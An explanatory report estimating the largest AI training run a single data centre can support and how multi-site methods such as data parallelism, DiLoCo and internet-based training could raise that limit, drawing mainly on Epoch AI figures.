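The largest developers have chips in many data centres, often hundreds of kilometres apart. They can use their whole fleet for one run only if chips in different places can train the same model together. A developer that keeps each run in one place is limited to the largest run that one data centre can support in a given time. This limit, the site ceiling, is lower than the limit for the whole fleet.

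### The largest run at one site

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The estimate is based on ten successive records, and repeating it with plausible errors in the data gave growth rates from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. By late November the record was almost 1.5 million H100e, at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. SpaceXAI began clearing land there in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the company had 110,000 Nvidia GB200s running by that October and added 330,000 GB300s by June 2026.

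The table shows the largest 100-day training run that each leading site could support at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would double the figures in the last column.

| Data centre | Users | H100e | Largest 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1.48 million | 5.0e27 FLOP |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 1.02 million | 3.5e27 FLOP |
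| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 0.82 million | 2.8e27 FLOP |
| Prometheus | Meta | 0.77 million | 2.6e27 FLOP |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 0.77 million | 2.6e27 FLOP |
| Hyperion (expected January 2028) | Meta | 3.7 million | 1.3e28 FLOP |

Every site in the table could support a run of more than 2e27 FLOP, twice the highest public guess for a completed run. Colossus 2 could repeat the estimated computation for Grok 4 in ten days. In early 2025, the same run would have occupied most of the largest site for 100 days. Since then, the largest site has grown about sevenfold, while public estimates of the largest run have at most doubled.

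These ceilings are probably too high. Three companies share Colossus 2, so none can plan on having all of it. Epoch AI also counts nearby buildings, usually within 10 km of each other, as one data centre if they share an owner or operator. If no fast network connects the buildings, the site is larger than any training cluster inside it. However, Epoch AI's data cover less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, so it may have missed a larger site, most likely outside the United States.

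The capacity of the largest site will probably rise unevenly. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expects a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach 3.5 million H100e in November and Hyperion to reach 3.7 million two months later. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calculated that the largest training run in two years could use around 2.5 million H100e if the training trend held. Even on that trend, the largest run at the start of 2028 would fit at a single site.

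Starting from a run of 1e27 FLOP at the end of 2026 gives a later date. If runs grew 5-fold a year and the largest site 3.3-fold, runs would outgrow the site in late 2030. If the largest site grew only 2.5-fold a year, the date would be spring 2029.

The record matters less to a developer whose chips are spread across many medium-sized sites. Epoch AI's June data list 17 Google data centres, which together should have about 2.6 million H100e by the end of 2026. The largest, at New Albany in Ohio, should have 0.33 million, an eighth of the total. In 100 days, Google could do a run of about 1.1e27 FLOP at its largest site, or 9e27 FLOP across all 17 if it used them for nothing else. OpenAI is in a similar position, since Abilene has about 15% of the 7 million H100e that its fleet may reach at the end of the year.

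China's sites are much smaller. An Alibaba data centre at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. A Chinese developer training a model with 1e27 FLOP in China would therefore have a stronger reason than an American developer to combine sites.

### How several sites train one model

Inside a data centre, developers divide the work in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism splits each large multiplication among several chips. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few of the model's layers, and data parallelism gives each group a full copy of the model and a different part of the text. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers match these methods to the speed of the connections. Tensor parallelism exchanges the most data, so engineers keep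 it inside a server, where links carry hundreds of gigabytes per second, compared with tens between servers.

Data parallelism needs only one exchange for each update of the model, which makes it the natural choice for the slow links between sites. Each update has five steps:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. The training program divides the next batch of text among the sites in proportion to their computing power.
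3. Each site calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the errors on its part of the batch.
4. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Every site applies the same average change, so the copies are still identical when the next batch begins.

Only the gradients have to cross between sites at each update, since each site can store its part of the training text in advance. The gradient has one number for each parameter, so sites training a model with trillions of parameters have to send trillions of numbers at every update. They usually pass these numbers round a ring. Each site adds its own numbers to a running sum, and the finished sum then travels round the ring to every site. Each link therefore carries about twice as much data as the gradient contains.

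### How long each exchange takes

The time for one exchange has two parts:

**exchange time = signal travel time + data sent ÷ bandwidth**

Bandwidth is the number of bits a link can carry per second. More fibres and switches increase it, but nothing can reduce a signal's travel time much, because light in ordinary glass fibre takes about 5 microseconds to cover a kilometre.

In 2024 Epoch AI considered a deliberately pessimistic case in which an 11,000 km loop of fibre connects the major American data centres. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each exchange needs two trips, so it takes 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run would have time for about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per batch, the model could train on about 1e16 tokens, enough for a run of 6e31 FLOP. That is over 10,000 times the site ceiling of Colossus 2, so distance alone does not prevent training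 across a continent.

Bandwidth is a tighter limit. Epoch AI considered a model with 16 trillion parameters, 8 bits per gradient value, and a single switch that handles 51.2 trillion bits per second. Sending twice the gradient, or 256 trillion bits, takes about 5 seconds (Epoch AI gives 4.9, presumably from an unrounded model size). Travel time adds only a tenth of a second. At 5 seconds per update, a 300-day run could reach about 3e28 FLOP.

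A developer can install more switches to increase the bandwidth between data centres. Epoch AI thought 8 to 32 switches per connection were achievable and that switches would keep improving. It expected links of 4,000 to 20,000 Tbps by 2030, enough for training runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP.

### A ten-gigawatt run across 23 sites

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* described a more specific design. It used 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each, over 10 gigawatts in total. Each plant would have a data centre beside it, and 4,800 km of dedicated fibre would join the data centres in a ring. Together the sites would have about 9 million H100e, six times as many as Colossus 2 has now.

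The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. That takes about 5e28 FLOP, which the 23 sites could perform in 100 days in 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation. Epoch AI aimed to limit the time spent on exchanges to 5% of the computing time, so that they would add at most five days to the run.

| | 2024 calculation | 2025 calculation |
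|---|---|---|
| Length of the network | 11,000 km | 4,800 km |
| Model | 16 trillion parameters | 72 trillion parameters |
| Bits per number sent | 8 | 16 |
| Bandwidth of each link | 51.2 Tbps | 6,000 Tbps |
| Signal travel time | 0.11 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Time to send the data | 4.9 seconds | 0.19 seconds |
| Total for one exchange | 5 seconds | about 0.22 seconds |

The later design sends data both ways round the ring at once, so each direction of a link carries the gradient only once. A bandwidth of 6,000 Tbps is 30 times that of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but it costs little compared with the data centres. Epoch AI estimates the cost at $290 million for the fibre and $120 million for the switches, compared with about $90 billion for the data centre buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

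The design depends heavily on the size of each batch. Larger batches mean fewer updates and exchanges, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, adding text to a batch hardly improves the update. Epoch AI extrapolated from published experiments to estimate a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. At that size, the run needs 1.8 million updates, one every 4.8 seconds, and an exchange of 0.22 seconds fits within the 5% target.

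DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used batches of at most 63 million tokens. If the imagined model were limited to batches of that size, it would need 32 million updates, one every 0.27 seconds. The same gradient exchange would then make the run about 80% longer, unless the sites could send gradients while computing. Nobody has published a test with batches of a billion tokens at this scale, so batch size is a larger uncertainty than the cost or length of the fibre.

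Epoch AI also assumed that engineers had already solved the problems of coordinating chips within each data centre, which may be harder than connecting the sites. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that with existing technology, three-month runs beyond about 2e28 FLOP would be inefficient, because moving data within and between chips would take longer than the arithmetic. The run across 23 sites exceeds that limit, as would a run of the same size and length on one campus.

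Keeping the copies identical also means that every site must finish its part before any site can continue, so one slow or broken group of chips delays all the others. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Runs with more chips have more failures, and long-distance links add to them.

### Sharing updates less often

A developer can avoid most of this traffic by letting each site train alone for a while. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It adapts a technique for training on data that cannot leave people's own devices. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) sets out the procedure:

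1. Every site receives the current shared model.
2. Each site trains its own copy for *H* steps on its own text, using an ordinary training method, and sends nothing.
3. Each site subtracts its final parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second method, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared model, and the next round begins.

With *M* sites, the average difference is

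**Δ = (1 ÷ *M*) × sum over all sites of (starting parameters − parameters after *H* steps)**

In its simplest form, the outer optimiser then calculates

**new shared parameters = starting parameters − *r* × Δ**

where *r* sets the size of the change. With *r* = 1, the new model is just the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo's designers got much better results by adding momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' changes into the current one.

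Since the sites exchange data once every *H* steps instead of every step, total traffic falls by a factor of *H*. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the designers used intervals of up to 500 steps with only a small loss in performance. For the 16-trillion-parameter model, one 5-second exchange every 100 steps would add an average of only 0.05 seconds per step.

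DiLoCo still sends the whole model in one burst, so the link needs high peak bandwidth but sits idle between bursts. A successor, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. It also shortens each number sent to 4 bits. Epoch AI estimates that Streaming DiLoCo needs about one-hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

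### How much learning the saving costs

DiLoCo is not mathematically equivalent to ordinary training. During the *H* local steps, the copies diverge because each trains on different text, and averaging their changes gives a worse update than training them together would. Adding local steps or sites makes this worse.

According to Epoch AI's reading of one set of scaling experiments, going from one copy to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every eightfold increase cost the same again, the useful compute of *N* equal sites would grow as

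***N*^0.8**

Two sites would then be 1.7 times as useful for training as one, and eight would be 5.3 times as useful. Splitting a run among 10,000 small computers would require about six times as many operations as training in one place. The loss looks tolerable for a developer with a few large sites, especially if the alternative is to leave the other sites out.

The loss may be smaller in large models. Several experiments have found that DiLoCo matches ordinary training and does relatively better as models grow. Such comparisons need care, however. The developers of Photon, a related system, reported better results than central training, but *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) points out that Photon made about eight times as many updates for the same number of tokens. Some of its advantage may have come from the extra updates, which a single data centre could also make.

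### The largest tests

The most advanced version is Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, which lets sites train at different speeds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each group of chips trains continuously. At each step, a central program collects one of the model's 24 fragments from whichever groups are ready, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends the updated fragment back in the background. If one group fails, the others keep training.

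Douillard and colleagues simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year, so that some chip failed every 26 seconds. When the chips were divided into eight independent groups, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful training. With conventional training, the figure was 58% if training could continue with fewer chips after a failure, and 27% if it could not. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement of the work (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% only with the 27%, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be for a developer that already uses the better conventional method.

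The quality of the models hardly changed. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens under these simulated failures, averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 69.7% for a conventionally trained model.

Google has also used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of only 2 to 5 billion bits per second (Gbps). Sending one full gradient for such a model at 16 bits per number would take nearly 40 seconds at 5 Gbps, so ordinary data parallelism would leave the chips idle most of the time. Douillard reports that the new method was more than 20 times faster. In a separate simulation with eight data centres, it needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary data parallelism.

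Other groups have trained larger models over the public internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that independent participants trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. The project was open to anyone with suitable hardware and rewarded participants for the computing power they contributed. Each participant had at least eight Nvidia B200s and ran 30 training steps locally between exchanges. From every block of 4,096 numbers, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. Participants kept the unsent remainder and added it to the next round so that the information was not lost.

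Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. The models were trained on different text, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distributed training. The scores still suggest that slow links did not seriously harm the model's performance.

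For Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues instead divided the model's layers among participants, so that people with ordinary gaming chips could join without storing the whole model. This normally requires far more traffic than data parallelism, but they compressed the signals between layers about 100-fold. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines joined and left 1,276 times in total, and the run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a central cluster of H100s.

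The table gives the approximate compute of the main tests, assuming six FLOP per parameter per token. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience are earlier training runs done over the internet by the companies Prime Intellect and Nous Research, respectively.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Fraction of Grok 4's estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6e22 FLOP | 1/8,000 |
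| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9e23 FLOP | 1/1,700 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 5B test | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3e22 FLOP | 1/17,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8e23 FLOP | 1/1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6e22 FLOP | 1/19,000 |

The published tests of low-communication training are therefore at least roughly a thousand times smaller than a frontier run. Google may have run larger tests without publishing them.

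### How far internet training could grow

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, four times as fast as frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, both from 2026, are no larger than the largest internet run Epoch AI already knew of, which used about 6e23 FLOP, so they are not evidence that the 20-fold growth has continued.

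Without newer methods, bandwidth is a severe obstacle to training over the internet. A home connection that uploads 60 million bits per second would need about eight days to exchange one gradient for DeepSeek-V3, and about 5,000 years for the whole run. Epoch AI thinks much larger internet runs are technically feasible with methods that exchange data less often and compress it heavily.

The harder problem is getting enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4e18 FLOP/s. At that rate, it would perform about 2e25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and AI hardware of the same value could support a training run of about 3e27 FLOP. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and an AI project of that size would need to offer rewards on a similar scale. Epoch AI concludes that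 training runs over the internet are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, and that frontier companies have little reason to try them because they can afford more efficient data centres.

Training over the internet matters to governments because there is no large data centre for them to inspect. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* concluded in 2025 that governments should still be able to track who trains frontier models. Covenant-72B supports that view for now, because its training used only about 1/200 of the 1e26 FLOP threshold in California's and New York's laws.

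### Reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In reinforcement learning, different chips can generate separate attempts at a task without exchanging data. A developer can therefore send a copy of the model to each site, generate and score attempts there, and collect the results at a central site that updates the parameters.

The results are small. An attempt of 30,000 tokens takes up roughly 100 kilobytes as text, whereas the gradient of a trillion-parameter model takes up at least a terabyte. The sites still need new copies of the model, and sending a trillion-parameter copy at 8 bits per parameter would take 27 minutes at 5 Gbps. But the sites can keep working with the old copy in the meantime. Epoch AI reports that developers often use attempts from a model that is two to five updates out of date.

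Prime Intellect demonstrated this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines connected over the internet ran the model to generate attempts at training tasks, using four times as much computing power as the machines that updated it. The imbalance was partly deliberate, because the system discarded groups of attempts that all scored about the same, from which the model could learn nothing.

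At that ratio, a developer could update the model at one site and generate attempts with four times as much capacity elsewhere, so the site ceiling would apply to only a fifth of the computing power in that stage. As developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, the size of their largest data centre should matter less. However, Prime Intellect trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, in one place, which suggests that a central cluster is still more convenient for those who can get one.

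### Frontier runs across several sites

Developers have trained frontier models in more than one building since at least 2023, when Google reportedly used several data centres for Gemini Ultra. Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 across buildings, using ordinary data parallelism. Epoch AI infers from the likely size of the run that it occupied two to four nearby buildings, possibly all on the New Albany campus. If they were all on that campus, the run would count as single-site under Epoch AI's definition. The inferred 18,000 to 180,000 TPUs amount to at most 83,000 H100e.

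When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said it had pretrained the model in several data centres at once, but it did not disclose how many or how far apart they were. In May 2025, Nvidia demonstrated training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart, but it did not produce a frontier model this way.

Google's sites are well placed for training across data centres. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes groups of Google campuses around Omaha and around Columbus that are close enough together to keep exchange times very short. Epoch AI projects that the Columbus and New Albany sites will together have about 0.55 million H100e at the end of 2026, two-thirds more than New Albany alone. *xAI's Colossus 2 first gigawatt datacenter* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) called Colossus 1 the largest single cluster of its time but made an exception for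 Google because of its skill in training across data centres.

Microsoft has announced a network to connect its largest AI data centres for training, including the Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. The Wisconsin site had about 0.45 million H100e in spring 2026. With Atlanta's 0.77 million, the two would have 1.2 million, which is enough for a 100-day run of about 4e27 FLOP but less than Colossus 2 has alone. There is no public evidence that Microsoft or OpenAI has trained a frontier model across both sites. In June 2026, Epoch AI described training clusters that span several campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below frontier scale.

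### Power as a reason to distribute

The main reason to use several sites is to get more electricity. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* forecasts that the largest runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts if training trends continue. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI expected a single campus to get 1 to 5 gigawatts by then, and a network of American sites to get 2 to 45 gigawatts. A campus could therefore support a training run of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP, and a network could support one of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP.

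Smaller sites are easier to connect to the grid, partly because requests for more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build power lines for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt, and a sudden change in demand at a ten-gigawatt site could destabilise a regional grid. Smaller sites can also use existing spare capacity. One study that Epoch AI cites found room for 76 gigawatts of new data centres on the American grid if the centres cut their consumption for 22 hours a year.

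Present training runs do not need more than one data centre. Colossus 2 has about 845 watts of capacity for chips and other computing equipment per H100e. At that rate, a 100-day run of 1e27 FLOP would draw about 250 megawatts, a fifth of the site's 1,246 megawatts. New Carlisle has also passed a gigawatt. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that companies would first enlarge single campuses as far as they could, because linking sites requires extra engineering and permits for long fibre routes. The largest companies have done this. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer several linked sites once a cluster exceeds about 10 gigawatts.

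Some developers cannot wait until then. A developer that rents chips has to use them where its suppliers have power, and connecting existing sites may be quicker than waiting years for a larger one.

### What distribution adds

Training across several sites raises the limit on a run from the capacity of the developer's largest site towards that of its whole fleet. For OpenAI at the end of 2026, the limit would rise from about 1 million H100e at Abilene to perhaps 7 million. If half of the fleet were needed to serve customers, the remaining 3.5 million could support a 100-day run of about 1.2e28 FLOP, 3.4 times as much as Abilene could. With training runs growing 5-fold a year and OpenAI's capacity growing 3.3-fold, that extra room would last about three years.

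Training across several data centres does not add to the world's stock of chips, however, so the world ceiling stays the same. Most chips at the other sites are already used to answer customers' questions or run experiments, so a larger training run takes capacity from that work. Even if the network allows a developer to move those chips into one run, the developer must still decide whether doing so is worthwhile.

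Distributed training can use some chips that would otherwise sit idle. Customer demand falls at night, and a run that lets chips join and leave can use the spare ones. Douillard and colleagues tested this by training a small model on four groups of chips and adding twelve more groups for half of the computation. Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 62% of the original time, close to the theoretical minimum of 50%, while conventional training took 80%. With one extra group, conventional training took 7% longer than with none, because adding and synchronising the new chips took time.

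Google also used the same method to combine two generations of TPU that ran at different speeds, without harming the model. A developer could therefore keep training on older chips after buying newer ones, though the older chips would add little capacity to a fast-growing fleet.

Distribution might also increase the installed base, if buyers have chips they cannot switch on because their main sites lack power. But installing every chip that was sold but not yet working at the end of 2025 would have raised the world ceiling by only about a quarter, equivalent to about three months of growth.
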